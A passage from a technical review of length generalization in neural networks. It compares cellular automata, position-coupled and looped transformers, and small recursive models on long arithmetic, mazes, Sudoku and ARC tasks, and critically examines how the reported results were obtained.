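| 10,000 | 100 | 16 | 10,001 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 18 | 100,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

The addition model has only 99 parameters and trained in about 24 seconds. It also passed the long-carry test that defeated the Neural GPU.

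However, training supplied the correct next state for every task, so SEAD did not have to discover how to add. A cell's running parity depends on its own bit and its left neighbour's answer, which gives four cases. One place in a sum has two bits and an incoming carry, which gives eight. Short training examples cover all of these cases many times. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* acknowledges that training on final answers alone might require backpropagation through time, which would take more computing resources.

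SEAD's cells hold discrete symbols, so its trained rule amounts to a finite table that anyone could check in full, as with a designed adder. The single parity test at a million bits is therefore less of a weakness than it seems.

The Rule 110 test is the least informative of the three. Wei trained SEAD on random rows of 32 cells, again with the next row supplied, and it predicted single steps perfectly on rows of up to 1,000 cells. Rule 110's table has only eight entries, one for each neighbourhood, and the longer rows contain no new neighbourhoods. The result still implies that SEAD can run Rule 110 indefinitely, since rounding prevents errors from building up.

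### Multiplication on a grid of partial products

The second paper, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026), addresses a harder task, multiplication. Wei trained an automaton with 321 parameters on numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers, about 683 times as long as the longest in training, without error.

The input is a grid with n columns and 2n rows. If the bits of the two numbers are a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the lowest, the cell in row i and column j starts as aᵢ × bⱼ. The lower half of the grid is empty. Two things happen at each step:

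- every value outside the left column moves one cell down and one to the left;
- every cell in the left column keeps its remainder after division by 2, sends half of the rest to the cell below as a carry, and adds whatever arrives.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid develops as follows:

```
          step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3
ones       1 1      1 0      1 0      1 0
twos       1 1      2 0      0 0      0 0
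fours      0 0      1 0      2 0      0 0
eights     0 0      0 0      0 0      1 0
```

At step 3, the left column contains a one and an eight, so the product is 9. The tests took only slightly more steps than there were bits, with 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits.

Wei concludes that the long-range dependency in multiplication is a "mirage" created by how people usually write the problem and which network they use. This is partly right, since the rule needs only neighbouring cells. But the starting grid already contains every partial product. A program outside the automaton builds that grid by copying each bit of one number next to every bit of the other, which brings distant digits together. The automaton only has to add up the results, whereas the Neural GPU received the two numbers end to end and had to combine them itself.

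This layout also needs a lot of memory and computation. Two 4,096-bit numbers contain 8,192 bits, but their grid has about 34 million cells. Wei notes that the total work grows with n³.

As with SEAD, training supplied the correct next state. A program ran the true rule for a random number of steps, and the network learned to predict the grid one step later. The network also received a channel showing whether each value was odd or even, which is most of the information it needs to work out a carry. All ten training runs with 321 parameters succeeded, as did nine of ten with 161 and three of ten with 81.

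For numbers longer than 16 bits, Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length. A complete check would be possible here too. Cells in the left column never hold more than 3, and all others hold 0 or 1, so fewer than 10,000 different neighbourhoods can occur.

### Why other networks failed on the same grid

Wei gave the same grids and next-state examples to three transformers with different position codes, to Mamba (a network that processes its input in order and updates a fixed-size memory), and to a small network that processes one cell at a time. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly in training, but that their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers when they repeatedly applied the rule they had learned.

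The claim about single steps cannot be true of the network that sees one cell at a time, because its input does not show whether a 1 is about to arrive from a neighbour. The training data may explain how such a network could still score well. The true rule ran for up to 4n steps, but a multiplication takes only about n + 2, so in more than half of the training grids the multiplication had probably already finished, and the correct prediction was an unchanged copy.

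The experiment also increases both the grid size and the number of steps. A 16-bit problem has 512 cells, compared with at most 72 in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading differently over a larger grid. If so, they may already fail at a single step on a large grid. Repetition alone need not be a problem for attention, since Kavuncu and Hafez's looped transformers stayed accurate for hundreds of steps on a ring of fixed size.

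The failures show that correct next states and rounding are not enough to make a network work on longer numbers. All the networks had both, but only the convolutional one succeeded. Its filter covers nine cells however large the grid is, so a bigger grid gives it no new kinds of input.

### How far transformers get

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* says that improvements to transformers have extended them to only two or three times their training length. Position coupling had already done much better in 2024. A transformer normally gives each token its own position number, but Cho and colleagues gave the same number to digits with the same place value. For 653 + 49 = 702, with the answer written backwards and padded with a zero, the numbering could be:

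```
token      6 5 3 + 0 4 9 = 2 0 7 0
position   6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5
```

The transformer writes the lowest digit first, so each new digit depends only on digits in its own place and the place before it. In the example, 5 + 4 is 9, but the answer has a 0 in the tens place, so a carry must have come in and another must go on to the hundreds. Position coupling makes addition nearly local, much as aligned columns do for a cellular automaton.

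One-layer transformers trained on sums of up to 10 digits got over 95% of answers entirely correct at 70 digits. Training on 20 digits extended this length to 135, and training on 30 extended it to 200, the longest tested. In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits extended it to 500. Six-layer models did slightly worse, perhaps because they learned shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

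Unlike SEAD, these models make some errors, and they have a maximum length because the number of position codes is fixed in advance. Long carries are even rarer when adding random decimal numbers than random binary ones, so high accuracy on random sums is weak evidence that a model can handle long carries.

Written intermediate steps help with harder tasks. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combined them with several levels of position coupling. For parity, the transformer writes the running parity after each bit, so for 0101 it writes 0110. SEAD's cells compute the same sequence. The transformer was nearly perfect up to 100 bits. Without written steps, the methods they tested did no better than guessing just beyond the training lengths.

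With the same approach, models trained on sums of at most ten numbers of ten digits each could add up to 30 numbers of 30 digits each, with a median accuracy of at least 90%. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits could multiply 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78%.

Looped transformers can work without written steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes addition as n + 1 repetitions of the XOR and AND procedure from the 7 + 1 example. The training data contained only the answers and the number of loops needed for each length. A sum one digit longer gets one more loop, which encourages the network to learn a step it can repeat.

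Training does not reliably find a step that can be repeated to add longer numbers. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, with 32 random starts per method. On sums of 20 to 60 digits, the models trained with the number of loops matched to the sum's length averaged only 22% correct, even when tested with the best-performing number of loops. Some runs worked on much longer sums, while others failed soon after 20 digits.

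Varying the number of loops at random during training raised the average to 31% and reduced the differences between runs. Letting the network learn when to stop raised the average to 45%, or 39% when it also had to decide when to stop during the test. Kuo and colleagues conclude that training may not reliably find a solution for long inputs even when the design can represent one.

A looped transformer can be exact if its attention is restricted. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built one with 280 parameters for logical expressions in brackets. In each loop, it evaluates the most deeply nested brackets, with attention confined to the symbols inside each pair:

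```
((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0))
(1 AND 1)
1
```

A hand-set version of the network is proven correct for expressions of any depth, and versions trained only on expressions of depth one and two also generalized perfectly. The network finds the deepest brackets by counting across the whole expression, so it is not entirely local. It can therefore jump straight to the right place, and it needs few loops for an expression with many brackets side by side. The paper also reports perfect results on modular arithmetic, but does not test addition of long integers.

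### How much of the procedure training supplies

The exact results at great lengths have mostly come from models whose training included the correct intermediate steps, and this method can work without a cellular automaton. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a network that moves around a grid like the head of a Turing machine, reading and writing one cell at a time. The network learned by copying the moves of a correct program.

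Papazov and colleagues trained a network to do binary addition with 20 examples, using numbers of up to three digits. It made no errors on numbers of up to 3,850 digits, at which point they ran out of memory. Their tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, which are especially hard for the Neural GPU. The network also learned decimal multiplication and made no errors at up to 180 digits.

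The table compares what different models received in training:

| Model | Task | Training data | Longest in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | binary addition | answers | 20 bits | no errors on random 2,000-bit numbers, but fails on long carries |
| Position coupling | decimal addition | answers | 30 digits | over 95% correct up to 200 digits |
| Looped transformer with learned stopping | binary addition | answers | 19 bits | 45% correct on average from 20 to 60 bits |
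| Multi-level position coupling | decimal multiplication | answers and written steps | 10 digits | at least 78% correct up to 20 × 15 digits |
| Papazov and colleagues' agent | binary addition | every move | 3 bits | no errors up to 3,850 bits |
| SEAD | binary addition | every next state | 16 bits | no errors up to 1,000,000 bits |
| Wei's multiplication grid | binary multiplication | every next state | 6 bits | no errors up to 4,096 bits |

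Local rules have the best results, but the comparison is uneven. The Neural GPU, also a local model, had the same kind of trouble as transformers when it was trained on answers alone. Training runs varied widely, and high accuracy on typical inputs hid failures on unusual ones.

Intermediate steps also help transformers learn multiplication at a fixed length. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers when training began with written steps and gradually removed them. The same network failed to learn with ordinary training. Mamba failed on Wei's grid, but in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) it learned multiplication from written steps and the use of an external tool. After training with a first number of up to 20 digits, it was reliable up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested.

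A more direct test of locality would train a local rule with rounded states on answers alone. Wei came closer to this in a third paper, listed on the project page SEAD NCA. For each arithmetic expression, an automaton with 18,658 parameters received only one bit of feedback, at the edge of the grid. Its internal states came to resemble the steps of a standard parsing algorithm, with a correlation of about 0.71. But the task concerned the structure of the expressions, and the automaton did not have to calculate their values.

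## Mazes, Sudoku and ARC puzzles

Wei's multiplication grid worked because a program had already placed each bit next to the bits it had to interact with. A maze can't be prepared this way, because a single wall on the far side of the grid can determine whether a cell lies on the shortest route, and the distant cells that matter are different in every maze.

### Local rules that solve mazes

A rule that reads only neighbouring cells can still solve a maze if it runs for long enough. Suppose the maze has no loops, so only one route leads from the start S to the goal G. The rule then only has to fill in dead ends. An open cell turns into a wall (#) if at most one of the four cells beside it is open, while S and G count as open and never change:

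```
step 0     step 1     step 2
#######    #######    #######
S....##    S....##    S....##
##.#.##    ##.#.##    ####.##
##.#..G    ####..G    ####..G
#######    #######    #######
```

The side passage disappears in two steps, and the grid is then at a fixed point. In a larger maze, all the dead ends shrink at the same time, so the number of steps depends on the longest side passage.

If the maze has loops, this rule can leave several routes open. A different local rule can send a wave out from the start, spreading to neighboring open cells at each step. Each cell stores the direction the wave first came from. When the wave reaches the goal, a second signal follows these directions back and marks a shortest route. For a route of 114 cells, the wave and the return signal together take about 230 steps.

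Networks with small filters, close relatives of neural cellular automata, have learned to solve mazes far larger than those in their training data. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. After training on 9 × 9 mazes, the networks could solve 13 × 13 mazes by running for more steps. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) extended this to 59 × 59 mazes with two changes. The network received the original maze again at every step, and training also started from partly finished states, so the network had to learn to make progress from whatever state it was in. The mazes in both studies had only one route.

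### Cells that choose where to look

Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, relaxed the restriction to nearby cells. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter always reads the same nine positions around a cell. In their adaptive automaton, a small convolution first examines the cell's surroundings and computes three numbers for each of the nine positions: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a strength between 0 and 2. The filter then reads the shifted positions:

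output(p) = sum over n of wₙ × mₙ(p) × s(p + pₙ + Δₙ(p))

Here p is the cell's position and pₙ is the usual offset of the nth position in the filter. Δₙ is the shift, mₙ is the strength, s is the state at the resulting position, and wₙ is a learned weight that all cells share.

Shifts can be fractional. For a shift of 2.25 columns to the right, the filter takes 75% of the value two columns away and 25% of the value three columns away. The output therefore varies smoothly with the shift, so gradient descent can adjust the shift. At the start of training, all shifts are 0 and all strengths are 1, which makes the filter an ordinary convolution. Each cell uses three of these filters, which together require 81 shifts and strengths at every step.

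The formula doesn't limit the size of a shift, so the light cone no longer applies and the model is not strictly a cellular automaton. On a 30 × 30 grid, each cell still reads only 27 places per step, whereas a transformer's global attention compares it with all 900 cells. The adaptive cell can also use only information from its own surroundings to select those places.

### Results on 30 × 30 mazes

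Spitznagel and Keuper trained several versions on 1,000 mazes and tested them on 1,000 others, all from the Maze-Hard benchmark, which includes only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110. The table shows averages over five training runs. A path is valid if it connects the start to the goal without crossing a wall.

| What each cell reads | Valid path | Shortest path | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
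| 3 × 3 block | 2.5% | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 5 × 5 block | 24.8% | 10.8% | 105,000 |
| Nine cells spread over a wider area (dilated) | 74.3% | 64.3% | 150,000 |
| Shifted positions without strengths | 86.7% | 77.5% | 236,000 |
| Row, column and box filters | 93.8% | 81.3% | 280,000 |
| Shifted positions with strengths (adaptive) | 98.6% | 94.2% | 256,000 |

The light cone explains only part of the 3 × 3 version's failure. Training rollouts lasted 18 to 24 steps. Information can pass through wall cells, and the edges of the grid wrap around, so no cell is more than 15 rows or columns from any other. In principle, 24 steps are enough for a signal to reach every cell.

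A signal that follows the corridors, as in the wave method, travels a much shorter distance. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports an average shortest-route length of 113.79 for this dataset. Each cell skips about half of its updates, so the signal needs about two steps per cell and covers about 12 cells in 24 steps. Even if it sometimes cuts corners diagonally, it could take around 200 steps to get from start to goal, many times the length of a training rollout.

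A pool of earlier states let a partly drawn route keep growing in later rollouts, but the gradient never covered more than 24 steps. Training would therefore have done little to directly reinforce a wave that improves the answer only after 200 steps. The 3 × 3 result is what this training procedure found, and a 3 × 3 rule might do much better with longer rollouts. The networks of Bansal and colleagues started with small mazes, where a signal can follow the whole route during training.

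A wider view accounts for much of the improvement. The row, column and box filters that Spitznagel and Keuper designed for Sudoku reach only four cells in each direction, but they find a valid path in 93.8% of the mazes. Adaptive perception mainly helps find the shortest path. With shifts but no strengths, it does worse than the fixed Sudoku filters. The larger versions have up to 5.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, which may explain some of the difference.

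When tested without further training on mazes from a different generator, the adaptive model found a shortest path in all of the 20 × 20 mazes and 99.4% of the 30 × 30 mazes. These mazes may be easier because the generator was based on Prim's algorithm, which normally produces mazes without loops. The reported scores do not cover mazes larger than those in training.

Spitznagel and Keuper describe their work as the first use of neural cellular automata for spatial reasoning, but this overlooks earlier maze solvers. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (Xu and Miikkulainen, 2025) cites one that Endo and Yasuoka published in 2021. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), Earle, Yildiz and colleagues both hand-coded and trained automata to find shortest paths. Spitznagel and Keuper's new contribution appears to be the adaptive perception.

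### HRM and TRM

The main competitors on Maze-Hard are small looped transformers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced HRM, which has 27 million parameters and two modules. The fast module updates several times for each update of the slow module, which produces the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to TRM, a single two-layer network that keeps a current answer y and a set of working values z. With the puzzle as x, it repeats two operations:

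```
z ← net(x, y, z)     several times
y ← net(y, z)        once
```

TRM runs for up to 16 rounds, each containing three of these cycles. Training compares the answer with the target after every round, and the next round continues from the current y and z. This resembles training an automaton with a pool of earlier states. Gradients flow back through only the last cycle of each round.

HRM solved 74.5% of the mazes, TRM 85.3% and the adaptive automaton 94.2%, but the scoring differed. HRM and TRM had to reproduce the one route given in the dataset, whereas the automaton got credit for any shortest valid path. According to Huang and colleagues, most of these mazes have more than one shortest route. For this reason, *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses mazes with a single solution instead of this benchmark.

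TRM's training data also contained a mistake. Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged the dataset by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its route. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) point out that the original routes follow a fixed rule for choosing between equally short paths, which a rotated route can break. When they recomputed the routes, TRM reached 94.5%, averaged over the best checkpoints of two runs.

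TRM therefore matches the adaptive automaton even under stricter scoring. However, Glass and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the test mazes, and one of the two runs fell to 72.1% by the end of training. The automaton's clearest advantage is its smaller size, since TRM has about 27 times as many parameters.

### When attention helps

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested TRM without attention. This version mixes information between cells using a fixed table of learned weights, with a separate weight for every pair of positions.

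| How TRM mixes information | Sudoku-Extreme, 9 × 9 | Maze-Hard, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Fixed weights | 87.4% | 0.0% |

Both versions are global, because every cell can influence every other in one layer, but only attention can change the connections to suit the puzzle. Fixed connections are enough for Sudoku, where the same cells always constrain each other, whereas the walls of a maze determine which cells are connected.

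The size of the grid matters too. One table of weights has 81² = 6,561 entries for Sudoku but 900² = 810,000 for a maze, and the training set had only 1,000 different mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that this excess capacity and the inductive bias of attention probably explain the result. In *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the version with fixed weights again solved no mazes, while the version with attention solved 60.8%, well below the published figure. Accuracy also varied widely between checkpoints.

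Attention can also shorten the computation. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's maze solutions largely settle after the first update of the slow module, while its Sudoku solutions keep improving over many rounds. In principle, a network with global attention could solve a maze much as a carry-lookahead adder finds carries, with each layer joining stretches of route into stretches twice as long, so that seven layers would cover 128 cells. It is not known whether HRM does this.

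Rodrigues and Kang also found that looped transformers without HRM's two modules did about as well as HRM on Sudoku. Looping matters much more than the modules. In tests by Huang and colleagues, networks with up to 64 separate layers and no loop solved at most 2.6% of the Sudoku puzzles and none of the mazes, each of which had a unique shortest route.

### Sudoku

A Sudoku board is nine cells wide, so signals can cross it within a few steps. Spitznagel and Keuper trained their Sudoku automata on runs of 18 to 24 steps, the same as for the maze solvers, and tested them on runs of 1,500 steps. Each cell also received information about its position, from which it could determine its 3 × 3 box.

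Training did not require the automaton to reproduce a particular solution. Each cell gives a probability for every digit, and the main part of the loss is

average over all rows, columns and boxes of: sum over digits of (total probability of that digit − 1)²

A correct board has a loss of 0, because each digit appears exactly once in every row, column and box. A second term keeps the given clues in place. The table shows the share of boards solved, averaged over four training runs:

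| What each cell reads | 28–54 empty cells | 55–81 empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 block | 86.4% | 78.2% |
| 9 × 9 block | 71.6% | 39.8% |
| Row, column and box filters | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| Adaptive | 89.5% | 87.8% |

Strict locality does little harm here, since even the 3 × 3 version solved most of the hardest group. The 9 × 9 version did worst, and its results varied enormously between runs. The adaptive version was the most accurate but took 0.83 seconds per puzzle, about five times as long as the 3 × 3 version.

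Spitznagel and Keuper found that the adaptive filters had learned to read mostly relevant cells. Between 81% and 87% of their weight fell on the cell's own row, column or box, compared with 26% for random positions. This does not fully explain the higher accuracy, because the hand-designed filters read exactly those areas and did no better than a 3 × 3 block. The ability to change which positions each cell reads from step to step may matter more.

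The group with the most empty cells is easier than it sounds. A Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, so every puzzle with more than 64 empty cells has more than one, and the automaton may find any of them. On one puzzle with at least a million solutions, 997 of 1,000 runs ended with a valid board, and these runs found 303 different solutions.

Sudoku-Extreme, the set used for HRM and TRM, contains puzzles with unique solutions that can require a lot of trial and error. TRM's 87.4% on these puzzles is therefore not comparable with the adaptive automaton's 87.8%. Newer looped models do much better:

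- Glass and colleagues replaced TRM's two sets of values with a single state that keeps part of its old value at each step, much like the decay that stabilised Kavuncu and Hafez's looped transformers. Some parts of the state change quickly and others slowly. The model solved 91.2% of puzzles at the end of training, or 96.7% when it ran for four times as many rounds. Without the averaging, it solved only 55.0%.
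- Huang and colleagues reached 99.8% by running their model from 128 random starting states and choosing the run that came closest to a fixed point. They trained the model so that its stable states would correspond to correct solutions.

Another experiment shows that automata can meet a condition on the whole grid without long-distance communication. Spitznagel and Keuper trained automata to fill a grid with equal numbers of black and white cells. The 3 × 3 version succeeded 26% of the time, the 5 × 5 version 95% and the adaptive version 97%. A checkerboard satisfies this condition on a grid with an even number of columns, and a local rule can produce one without counting. Density classification is harder because the answer depends on the starting row.

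### ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a system can work out a new rule from very few examples. Each task typically shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply the transformation that links each pair to another grid. In one task, the solver has to fill every enclosed area with yellow. A local rule could do this by turning all the background cells yellow and then turning the outside cells back, starting at the edges of the grid and spreading inward.

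In an early test, Faldor and Cully used their software library, CAX, to train neural cellular automata on 1D-ARC, a simplified version of ARC with single rows of cells. Xu and Miikkulainen report that these automata outperformed GPT-4 but had difficulty with tasks such as counting.

Two groups then independently applied neural cellular automata to the full two-dimensional tasks. Both trained an automaton from scratch for each task, using only that task's examples. In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) tested 262 tasks whose input and output grids are the same size. A standard growing automaton solved 10.7% of them. Of four variants with private memory in each cell, the best solved 12.9% and the worst 6.5%.

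Xu and Miikkulainen excluded 138 of the 400 public ARC training tasks because the grid changes size, and another 90 because the test grid contains a colour that does not appear in the examples. Their automata solved 23 of the remaining 172 tasks (13.4%), or about 6% of all 400.

The excluded tasks show limits of these particular designs. An automaton cannot add or remove cells, although padding every grid to the maximum size could get around this. Xu and Miikkulainen gave each colour its own channel, so a rule learned for red does not carry over to blue. Guichard and colleagues add that automata on grids with joined edges have trouble with tasks that depend on where the edges are, such as the yellow-filling one, where the wave would have nowhere to start.

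Guichard and colleagues compared their automata's results with GPT-4.5's score of 10.3%. They estimated that the automata cost less than a tenth of a cent per task, compared with 29 cents for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5's score came from a different, private set of tasks, and the estimate for the automata covered only electricity.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are no longer a useful yardstick. By April 2025, as Guichard and colleagues note, a version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC by drawing 1,024 samples per task, at a very high cost. Small looped models do better than the automata on the original test, ARC-AGI-1, but score much lower on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025:

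| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' model | 50.0% | 8.3% |

These models get two attempts at each answer and learn from many tasks together, including up to 1,000 altered copies of each task. The automata had only the examples from a single task, so the gap between the results doesn't measure how much locality hurts performance.

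Most of the automata's failures seem to come from learning the wrong rule. In Xu and Miikkulainen's experiments, 95 automata fitted their examples almost perfectly, but only about a dozen of them solved the test grid. The distance between cells may have contributed to some failures, because each automaton ran for only ten steps and ARC grids can be 30 cells wide. But even when every cell receives information from the whole grid, a rule that reproduces two or three examples can be wrong in many ways.

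Random updates helped exclude some of these wrong rules. During training, Xu and Miikkulainen let cells skip updates at random, with a probability that varied between 0 and 0.75. This improved accuracy and consistency across the benchmark, even though many of the tasks did not seem to need random updates. They suggest that a rule that works only with one exact sequence of updates is more likely to have memorised the examples.
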